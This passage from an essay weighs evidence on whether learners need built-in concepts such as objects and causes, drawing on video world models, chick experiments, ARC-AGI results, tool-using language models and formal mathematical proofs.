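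In other recent tests, models generate video. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 1.5 million simulated examples of hidden, blocked, falling and colliding objects. Human judges ranked a model trained on these examples first among four that continue a given video. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) covers more of physics, including light, fluids and magnetism, and the best of eight video generators scored 57.76 out of 100.

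### Does a learner need to start with objects?

V-JEPA is a good counterexample to the strongest version of Marcus's claim, because it learned some expectations about objects without starting from a concept of them. PLATO supports a weaker version, that a built-in concept of objects makes learning quicker and helps it carry over to new situations. The two systems learned from different videos and took different tests, so their scores cannot show which approach is better. V-JEPA's failures do not show that a built-in concept of objects would have prevented them, because Bordes and colleagues did not test PLATO or a similar system on IntPhys 2. PLATO would also need someone to supply the masks, and dividing a cluttered, realistic scene into objects may be the hardest part of the problem.

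Like Lake and Baroni with their invented grammars, Xie and Alanwar put the structure into the training, by choosing videos in which balls always stayed in their boxes. The newly trained predictor was rather rigid. When they tested it on a moving ball without a box, it often kept predicting the ball for more than a second, even when later frames showed that the ball had gone.

Video from a child's point of view should be a better test of what ordinary experience can teach. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54 per cent, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52. All three scores are close to chance, so the experiment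 cannot show whether a child's view is better or worse for learning. The recordings also began when the children were six months old, and infants of that age already pass many tests of this kind.

Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by moving and seeing what happens. A baby who drops a spoon can connect the fall with letting go, whereas V-JEPA learns only from video. A baby of three and a half months has been awake for perhaps a thousand hours, more than the 128 hours of video that V-JEPA needed, but V-JEPA went through that video two thousand times. A network's success or failure at learning a concept from video therefore does not show whether infants learn that concept or are born with it.

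### What newborn chicks know

Newborn chicks allow a more direct test. They can walk on their first day and need no parent, so researchers can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes experiments in which each chick spent its first two weeks in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. The chicks could still recognise it from new angles. Networks trained on simulated footage from such a chamber also learned to do this, and like the chicks they relied on the order in which the views appeared.

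This suggests that an animal needs no built-in concept of an object to recognise one from a new angle. Even a single object provides a lot of experience, since a chick sees it thousands of times as it moves. The experience also has to be of the right kind. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

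Recognising an object is different from expecting it to still exist when hidden. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on chicken cognition, two-day-old chicks pass some tests with hidden objects but not others. They can choose the correct screen when it hides a ball they have imprinted on and follow as they would a mother hen. They are worse at predicting where a ball will stop from how it was moving before it disappeared.

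In 2024 Justin Wood, Spelke and three colleagues reported an experiment that separates learning from built-in knowledge more clearly. They raised some chicks in a virtual world where nothing hid anything else, and these chicks still passed tests of object permanence. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which a hidden object jumped to a different place, and none in which it stayed put. These chicks also behaved as if hidden objects stay put, whereas a learner that relied only on what it had seen would have expected them to jump.

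Object permanence therefore seems to be built into chicks, even though Xie and Alanwar trained a network to learn a version of it. This is the clearest reason not to assume that animals learn something the same way just because a machine can learn it. Human infants may differ from chicks, but researchers can't test this by raising babies in a world where hidden objects jump from place to place.

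## Acting in games whose rules are unknown or have changed

Researchers can change the rules of a video game, which they cannot do with the physical world a baby learns in. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Marcus has cited an experiment in which a network that had learned the game did badly once the researchers moved the paddle to a different height. He takes this as a sign of a general weakness in deep learning, which is that it relies on a largely stable world, while open environments are not stable.

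The argument resembles his earlier one about copying numbers. If the paddle's height never varies in training, a rule about the paddle and a rule about one row of pixels fit the training games equally well. Only the rule about the paddle still works when the height changes. Marcus argued in 2020 that Sutton's examples of general methods beating human knowledge all come from closed-ended domains, such as board games and speech recognition. His example of an open-ended problem was the Apollo 13 mission, whose crew had to fix an air filter on a damaged spacecraft while the oxygen ran down. He wants a system to keep an internal model of what things exist and how they relate, update it with each observation, and base its decisions on it.

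### A Breakout player that learns causes

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran the Breakout experiment at the company Vicarious AI. They compared their own system with A3C, a deep-learning method that learns directly which action to take and assumes nothing about what a game contains. Theirs, the Schema Network, works in three steps:

1. A vision system finds and tracks the things on the screen and lists their attributes, such as position.
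2. The Schema Network learns rules of cause and effect. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold now, this will be true at the next moment", for example that a ball touching the paddle will move up. Some rules predict rewards.
3. To choose an action, it works backwards from a reward through the rules that could bring it about.

Each rule is a template that applies to any suitable things at any position, so a rule about a ball meeting a paddle holds wherever the paddle is. In the terms used for the syllable patterns, it is an operation over variables. The Schema Network looks for rules that keep this total small:

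share of predictions that are wrong + C × number of conditions in the rules

Suppose there are 1,000 predictions and C is 0.001. A rule with three conditions adds 0.003 to the total, so it is worth having only if it corrects more than three predictions. Finding the best set of rules would take too long, so the program adds rules one at a time.

After training only on standard Breakout, the Schema Network could play versions with a shifted paddle, a wall across the middle of the screen, or several other changes. It also learned faster than A3C and transferred better. This is good evidence that starting with objects and a format for representing causes helps when a game changes.

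But the vision system had already divided the screen into objects, much as the simulator did for PLATO. As Kansky and colleagues point out, the changes to the game rearranged objects but did not alter how they move or what earns reward, so the learned rules still applied. If the paddle had started to swallow the ball, those rules would have been wrong too. And A3C was trained on only one arrangement of the game, so its failure does not show how a network would perform after training on many.

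### Retraining and adapting

The Schema Network had to handle each change immediately. Engineers can instead retrain a network by adjusting its weights on the new version of the game. Progressive Networks, another method that Kansky and colleagues tested, do this by freezing the old network and training a new one alongside it, which can use what the old one learned. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of games. Retraining is little use to a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen right away.

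A network with a memory can also adapt during a task while its weights stay frozen. Suppose that one of four objects opens a gate, and that the right object differs from task to task. A player gets four attempts per task. One without memory that picks objects at random succeeds once on average, while one that remembers its failures and repeats what worked succeeds 2.5 times. Training on thousands of such tasks, which is another case of meta-learning, therefore favours weights that make the network experiment first and then use the result.

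*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds. A program generates the worlds, each with its own game and sometimes other players. "Production rules" determine, for example, what two objects turn into when they touch. AdA can see these rules in some tasks but has to discover some or all of them in others. The world resets between attempts at a task, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier attempts. The memory uses attention, and a curriculum guides which tasks AdA practises on. To train larger versions, the team used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

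*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers a library of simpler grid worlds for the same kind of research. It credits this line of work with cutting adaptation time to "human levels and beyond", but reports that such agents need thousands of training tasks and that a single training run of AdA takes five weeks.

AdA is the best deep-learning reply to the Breakout example, because it could adapt to new tasks without a built-in theory of objects and causes, even when a task hid its rules. But DeepMind trained and tested it in worlds from the same generator. So although the world can change, AdA still relies on it coming from a stable family of worlds, which its designers chose, just as Lake and Baroni chose their invented grammars. A proper test would need new games written by somebody else.

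### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created such a test in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its experience and prior knowledge. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since a designer can produce it by giving a system enough practice or built-in knowledge. AlphaZero became highly skilled at chess over 44 million games, so by this definition its intelligence is modest. In terms of Marcus's formula, Chollet measures how much a learner achieves for a given k and e.

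To make the comparison fair, every task relies on the same small set of prior concepts, taken from Spelke's work on core knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists them as objects that persist, move and collide; basic geometry, such as symmetry and inside versus outside; simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing; and agents that pursue goals. Designers must avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". But these rules limit only the puzzles. A solver may have learned about objects from video or text, so a high score does not show that the concepts were built in.

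In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which usually combines several rules.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without first reasoning did badly, whatever their size. In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5 per cent through test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on each puzzle's own examples and so makes retraining hard to distinguish from adapting. High scores came sooner on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a neural system from NVIDIA trained on artificially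 generated puzzles, won in 2025 with 24 per cent of the private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the final competition with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams scored above 85 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading language models had, by accident or design, trained on so many puzzles similar to these that they hardly needed to adapt. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This weakens any inference from its score to unfamiliar situations, though it doesn't show that Gemini had seen the test puzzles. Marcus could say that the developers had brought the puzzles into the training distribution, much as adding odd numbers to the training data would have done for his copying network.

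### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, a way to select a cell, or both. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, but the first level of each game serves as a tutorial. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the system takes a, the level earns

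(h / a)²

with a cap for unusually fast play. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 earns 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 earns 1 per cent. Thinking time doesn't count, so the measure rewards economy with experience and ignores economy with computation.

The Foundation tested 486 members of the public and says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each game on their first attempt. A typical person may not be able to finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that h was at first based on the second-best player, but this rewarded luck, so the organisers based it on more typical play instead.

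When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model could see what an action had done but drew the wrong conclusion about the game. A harness, which is special software around a model, could help a great deal with one game and not at all with another. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another.

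For about six months, this looked like strong support for Marcus. But the models had done badly partly because they lost track of their earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 did three times as well when it could keep that reasoning and condense a long history. ARC Prize now reports separate scores for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

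| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. The easier baseline cannot explain a rise of this size. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

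GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact notation it invented for each game, recording where things were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the number after each verb identifies a coloured mechanism. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built symbolic models of a world, an approach he had urged for years. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works.

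The notes support Marcus's claim that a capable system uses symbols when it runs, but not the claim that designers must build in concepts such as object and cause, since the model may well have learned to write such notes from text and code. The model also uses more than the notes. Keeping its hidden reasoning raised the score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and that reasoning may or may not be symbolic.

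Language models can also do well when a harness imposes the structure. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models identify the objects in a game, write its rules as a program, check the program against past moves and plan with it. This is close to what the Schema Network did with Breakout, except that a language model decides what counts as an object. The result covers the easier public games, and a second model replayed those on which the first scored below 80.

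These results refute the prediction that networks will always fail in games they have not seen before, but they don't settle the argument about a world whose rules change. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic, with fixed kinds of goal and a narrow format. Later levels build on lessons from earlier ones, so what a player has learned generally stays true. A game that reversed one of its rules halfway through, without telling the player, would be closer to the situation Marcus complains about.

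### Searching for a short program

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network, built to test how well symbolic methods alone could solve the grid puzzles. For each puzzle, it searches for short programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. The search is evolutionary, meaning it varies promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-built detectors for core-knowledge patterns guide the search.

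AlexNot prefers short programs because it treats understanding as compression. In the standard version of this idea, a program that takes L bits to write down starts with a probability proportional to 2^−L. Suppose that two programs both reproduce the examples exactly, and that one takes 20 bits and the other 24. The ratio of their starting probabilities is

2^−20 / 2^−24 = 2^4 = 16

The examples don't change the ratio, because both programs fit them. If no other program fits, the shorter one has a probability of 16/17, or 94 per cent. If the two give different answers for the new grid, a solver should choose the shorter program's answer first and keep the other as a second guess. AlexNot also produces a range of answers with probabilities.

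The longer program can still be more probable if the shorter one makes mistakes. Suppose the 20-bit program gets one cell wrong in a 10-by-10 grid. Correcting it means specifying one of 100 cells and one of the nine other colours, which takes about 10 bits. The shorter program then needs 30 bits in total, against 24 for the longer one, so the longer program is 64 times as probable. The Schema Network's formula similarly trades off errors against conditions.

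The length of a program also depends on which concepts are built into the language. In a language with 64 instructions, each instruction takes 6 bits. If "mirror" is one of them, a program that mirrors a grid takes 6 bits. If a solver has to construct mirroring from five other instructions, the program takes 30 bits and starts out about 17 million times less probable. A blind search might have to try all 64^5 programs of that length, about a billion. The language without "mirror" can still express the rule, but a solver using it may never find it.

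AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, while NVARC had cost about $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. AlexNot needed no training puzzles, only the two to six examples in each task, but a good deal had to be built into its language and detectors. In Marcus's formula, it has a large k (innate knowledge) and almost no e (experience).

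Case and Danger also ran it together with NVARC, and the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24 per cent, but the exact gain is uncertain because the two figures may come from different sets of puzzles. The result suggests that the two solvers succeed on different puzzles. It is a modest success for hybrids, since either solver could run without the other and Chen's score of 91.25 per cent is far higher. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A score of this size therefore requires neither AlexNot's hand-built detectors nor a language model's general knowledge.

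### Can a learner acquire a new concept?

Every program that AlexNot can find was expressible in its language before it saw a single puzzle. One might therefore say that it never learns a new rule and only selects one it already had. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed the systematicity challenge against neural networks, made the same argument about people. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, set out the version from 1975:

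1. To learn a concept from evidence, a learner must form hypotheses about it and test them.
2. The learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has.
3. If the target is a combination of those concepts, the learner could already express it. If it is not, the learner cannot state the hypothesis at all.
4. Learning therefore cannot increase what a mind is able to express.

In a typical experiment, people see shapes and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. Fodor would say that they could already think "small or red" and have only become confident that this is what "dax" means. He allowed that a blow on the head or a drug might give someone a new concept, but he would not call that learning, because the cause would have no rational connection with the concept's content.

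In 1981 Fodor weakened one step of his argument, suggesting that a combination of concepts could count as learned if the mind first had it only as a hypothesis and could not use it in reasoning or memory until evidence supported it. But he strengthened another step by holding that most concepts expressed by a single word, notoriously including CARBURETOR, are not combinations and are therefore innate. By 2008 he denied that people could learn even the combinations.

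Rule and Piantadosi reply, first, that a mind may already be able to express anything a computer could, so learning adds no theoretical power. But time and memory are limited, and in practice new combinations change what a person can think. They also argue that most concepts have internal structure. A 1996 model of word learning, for example, builds LIFT from simpler parts, so that x lifts y when x causes y to go up. Finally, they reject the assumption that a person either has a concept or lacks it, and propose using tools from information theory to measure how fully a person has it.

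The mirror example shows why the first reply is a good one. Suppose a solver finds the five-instruction program for mirroring and stores it as a 65th instruction. If the next puzzle requires mirroring a grid and then recolouring it, the stored instruction shortens the program needed from six instructions to two, and the number of possible programs of that length falls from about 69 billion to 4,225. Fodor is right that the language can express nothing it could not express before. But the solver can now find in a second a rule that would previously have taken it years, and it is reasonable to call what it has acquired a new concept.

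Fodor's argument gives Marcus no advantage over LeCun. It applies equally to neural networks, because a network's design fixes in advance every setting of the weights that training could reach. If the argument succeeded, it would also make Marcus's ten primitives pointless, since OBJECT and CAUSE would be no more innate than CARBURETOR. If learners can instead build new concepts by combining existing ones, a better question is which concepts they need at the start to build the rest in a reasonable time. The word-learning model cannot show whether CAUSE is one of them, because CAUSE was already among its primitives.

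## Language models that use code, search and proof checkers

A learning system can sometimes use another program to perform an operation instead of learning to do it itself. For example, a language model that multiplies long numbers unreliably can write a line of Python code and have an interpreter, the program that runs the code, do the multiplication. The interpreter has variables and exact rules and needs no training, so it is clearly a symbolic system. Since 2025, Marcus has argued that AI companies depend on such programs throughout their products and have therefore adopted hybrid systems without saying so.

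### From "hitting a wall" to "vindicated"

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger networks and more data would not stop language models from reasoning badly or making things up. He proposed combining networks with symbol manipulation, and called it "blazingly obvious" that one would want both. The title got most of the attention. A month later OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, and the company's co-founder Greg Brockman posted a picture generated from the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall".

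In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) claimed that the companies had since proved the second part right. In 2023 OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter, which lets a language model run Python. Its 2025 model o3 used Python for only some problems. Marcus added that models which reason at length before answering use other symbolic techniques, such as trying several solutions and pooling the results. He also suspected that companies train their models on data generated by symbolic rules. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that Code Interpreter does put a program inside.

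Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the same argument in academic form. They complain that people credit language models with powerful reasoning when a separate symbolic program has done part of the work. In a footnote they ask whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, and leave the question open. The difference matters because a SAT solver does the reasoning itself, whereas an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. If the network has misunderstood the problem, the interpreter will run the program correctly but return a wrong answer.

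Marcus's favourite example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a language model edits files, runs programs and reads the results in a loop. After its source code leaked in 2026, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that a central component had 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, and that much of it was a huge set of IF-THEN rules. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a post on X, he also counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

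These numbers show that Claude Code is a hybrid in the broad sense, but not how much the symbolic part contributes. Web browsers also contain thousands of IF-THEN rules. To show that the rules made the difference, someone would have to run the same model with a much simpler control program, and Marcus cites no such test. The benefit of a control program can also depend heavily on the task, as the harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

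### Has the claim become weaker?

Many programmers were unimpressed by the essay. In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a commenter called ACCount36 summarized its argument as: models do better with Python, Python is symbolic, and so Marcus was right all along. "Looks like a surrender to me," the commenter added. Others accused Marcus of replacing the bold claim that language models are the wrong approach with the safe claim that they work better with a code interpreter.

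Marcus replies that he has always wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic tools. He quotes his 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", in which he wrote that he did not think "we need to abandon deep learning" and called it one tool among many, a power screwdriver that we need alongside hammers and wrenches. This refutes the charge that he only recently began to favor hybrids. On X, Marcus has also denied that he regards the companies' use of such tools as a failure.

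The critics have a stronger case about what he expected each part to do. In the same 2018 paper, Marcus proposed joining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", to symbolic systems, "which excel at inference and abstraction". When o3 solves a problem with Python, the network works out what the problem requires, writes the program and interprets the result, while Python only executes the steps. The network therefore does much of the inference and abstraction that Marcus had assigned to symbolic systems. His forecasts have also been less cautious than his recommendations. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, published in July 2024, he predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", which has not happened.

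Marcus also claims that the companies are building in the capacity to use code "rather than learning it". This is only partly true, because engineers supply the interpreter, but the model learned to write Python from examples that people wrote, and further training can teach it when to use it. In his formula, the interpreter belongs in *a*, the built-in algorithms, while programming skill comes from *e*, experience.

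Marcus does not think that adding an interpreter to a language model is enough. He wants much closer integration, and systems that can build explicit models of a situation as they go. Belle and Marcus likewise call neurosymbolic AI probably necessary but not sufficient.

Some leading researchers still reject even the modest version. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Sutton saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn. But Sutton objects mainly to handcrafted knowledge, and a Python interpreter contains no facts about chess, kitchens or people. It is about as general as a tool can be, so a system could use it without ignoring the bitter lesson.

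### How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof divide the work

DeepMind's mathematical systems of 2024 are much closer to the hybrid that Marcus had in mind. AlphaGeometry joins a language model to a symbolic deduction engine, which applies rules of geometry to the facts it has and adds every conclusion that follows. The two take turns:

1. The engine deduces all it can from the facts in the problem.
2. If it has not reached the goal, the language model suggests something new to draw, such as a point or a line.
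3. The engine starts again with the addition, and the cycle repeats until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

Suppose that a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine may get stuck because the figure contains only one triangle. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC, which creates two triangles, ABD and ACD, with three pairs of equal sides. The engine deduces that these triangles are congruent, and hence that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D needs no proof because every segment has a midpoint, and an unhelpful point would waste time without making the proof invalid.

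The engine also supplied the training data. DeepMind generated random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that did not appear in the conclusion, and the language model learned from these proofs which added points tend to help. On 30 past Olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the trained language model. Marcus can cite this as a success for hybrids, and LeCun can point out that the learned suggestions worked better than the hand-written rules.

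AlphaProof covers other areas of mathematics and uses Lean, a proof assistant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof assistant checks the logic of a proof algorithmically, but requires every step to be written out, however trivial. AlphaProof's network suggests a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns whatever remains to be proved. For example, a step that splits "P and Q" into two goals leaves P and Q to prove separately. A search explores many sequences of steps, as AlphaZero's search explores moves, with a completed proof as the equivalent of a won game. Successful proofs become training data for the network.

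At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine or Lean. Human graders checked the proofs. According to Kumar (2026), Harmonic's system Aristotle also proved five of the 2025 problems, using Lean.

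Both routes reached the same score, so it is hard to maintain that a symbolic engine is indispensable. By the summer of 2025, Olympiad problems could be solved without a separate solver. Belle and Marcus argue that such a solver seems "unavoidable" because language models are so unreliable at changing variables and symbols without losing the thread, which they consider a hallmark of logical reasoning.

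Marcus could reply that Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them, which he counts as a symbolic technique. But people also try several approaches to a problem, and hardly anyone in 2022 used "symbol manipulation" to mean a network writing out alternatives in English. If every system that tries more than one answer is a hybrid, no success by a reasoning language model could count against his position. Deep Think's success is better evidence for his 2022 concession that a system could learn to manipulate symbols, though we can't tell from a proof in English how the network produced it.

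### The same model with and without tools

Comparing one model with and without a tool is more informative than arguing about labels. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, published such comparisons when they released their 2025 models.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition | 88.9% | 98.4%, with Python |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5%, with Python |
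| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 25.4% | 38.6%, with Python and web search |

Access to Python cut o3's error rate on AIME from 11.1 to 1.6 per cent. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can sometimes find it by trying all the possibilities. Marcus called xAI's graph of the Grok 4 results among the most vindicating things he had ever seen. The Grok comparison is weaker, because Grok could also search the web, which is different from manipulating symbols, and nobody can tell from the total how much of the gain came from Python.

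In other cases, designers build the symbolic part into the system. Scientific American describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic algorithm works out how they are related. Mao says that a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth as many. This supports Marcus's view that a system with the right structure needs less experience to learn. The reduction is largest when the designer knows in advance what kind of question to expect.

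### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested language models without any tools. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move. Models that reasoned at length beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds solved none of the largest. As the puzzles neared the size where they failed completely, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had room for more. Supplying the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Marcus called the paper a knockout blow for language models.

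Critics objected that the models had to write out every move. To shift n discs, a player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the smaller ones back on top. The number of moves therefore satisfies

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 32,767 with fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for fifteen discs is roughly 328,000 tokens long, which exceeds the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. The solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550, so length alone cannot explain the failures that Marcus cites at that size.

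Small errors might explain why language models suddenly fail on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of solving four discs, which take 15 moves, is 0.99^15, or 86 per cent. For eight discs, which take 255 moves, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and for ten discs, which take 1,023, it is about 1 in 29,000. A model with a low, constant error rate would therefore seem to collapse suddenly. This calculation is simplified, since real systems can go back over their work, but it shows that a steep fall doesn't necessarily mean the network lacks the general rule.

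The best-known reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses it as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. It did begin as a joke, but its objection about the river crossings is correct.

Another group found that models such as o3 did much better on the Tower of Hanoi when they wrote a program, and Marcus and his critics agree on this result. The program is a few lines long and works for any number of discs, because the number is a variable. A model that can write it has a general solution in one important sense, even if it cannot carry out hundreds of steps itself without a mistake. Marcus is right that language models were no substitute for conventional algorithms in 2025, but he went too far in taking their failures as proof that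 they had no general solution.

In 2026 Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University extended the debate to robotics. Their hybrid system, which used a symbolic planner, solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the better of two networks that turn images and instructions directly into actions. On an unseen four-block version, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and both networks failed every time. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus concedes that Duggan and colleagues designed the hybrid for this task, and that a general system would have to identify the structure each task needs without being given it.

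### Finding a proof and checking one

By late 2026 language models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, often with a Lean proof attached. A finished Lean file doesn't show whether symbolic tools helped to find the argument or only checked it, so these proofs alone are not clear evidence for hybrid AI.

The clearest example of checking is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that Claude translated a proof into Lean in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. The main ideas were already known, but Claude still had to find many missing steps. A model can also find a new result that is formally proved later. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem of Paul Erdős's in May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points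 in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The repository *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a Lean proof of the result.

Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem, published on 2 December, seems to follow the same pattern. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that send each point of a space to a point of the same space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, the operator that inserts a 0 at the front of an infinite sequence of numbers always produces a sequence that begins with 0, so the sequences that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed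 a bounded operator that has no other invariant subspace.

The argument is only five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and that the Lean version passed three independent checkers. A proof that short owes its success to an idea, and people could follow it without Lean. The audit also illustrates that people still have to check the formal statement, because Lean can verify a proof of a theorem other than the intended one. Here, somebody had to confirm that the statement was about Hilbert spaces, since counterexamples were already known for Banach spaces, a broader class.

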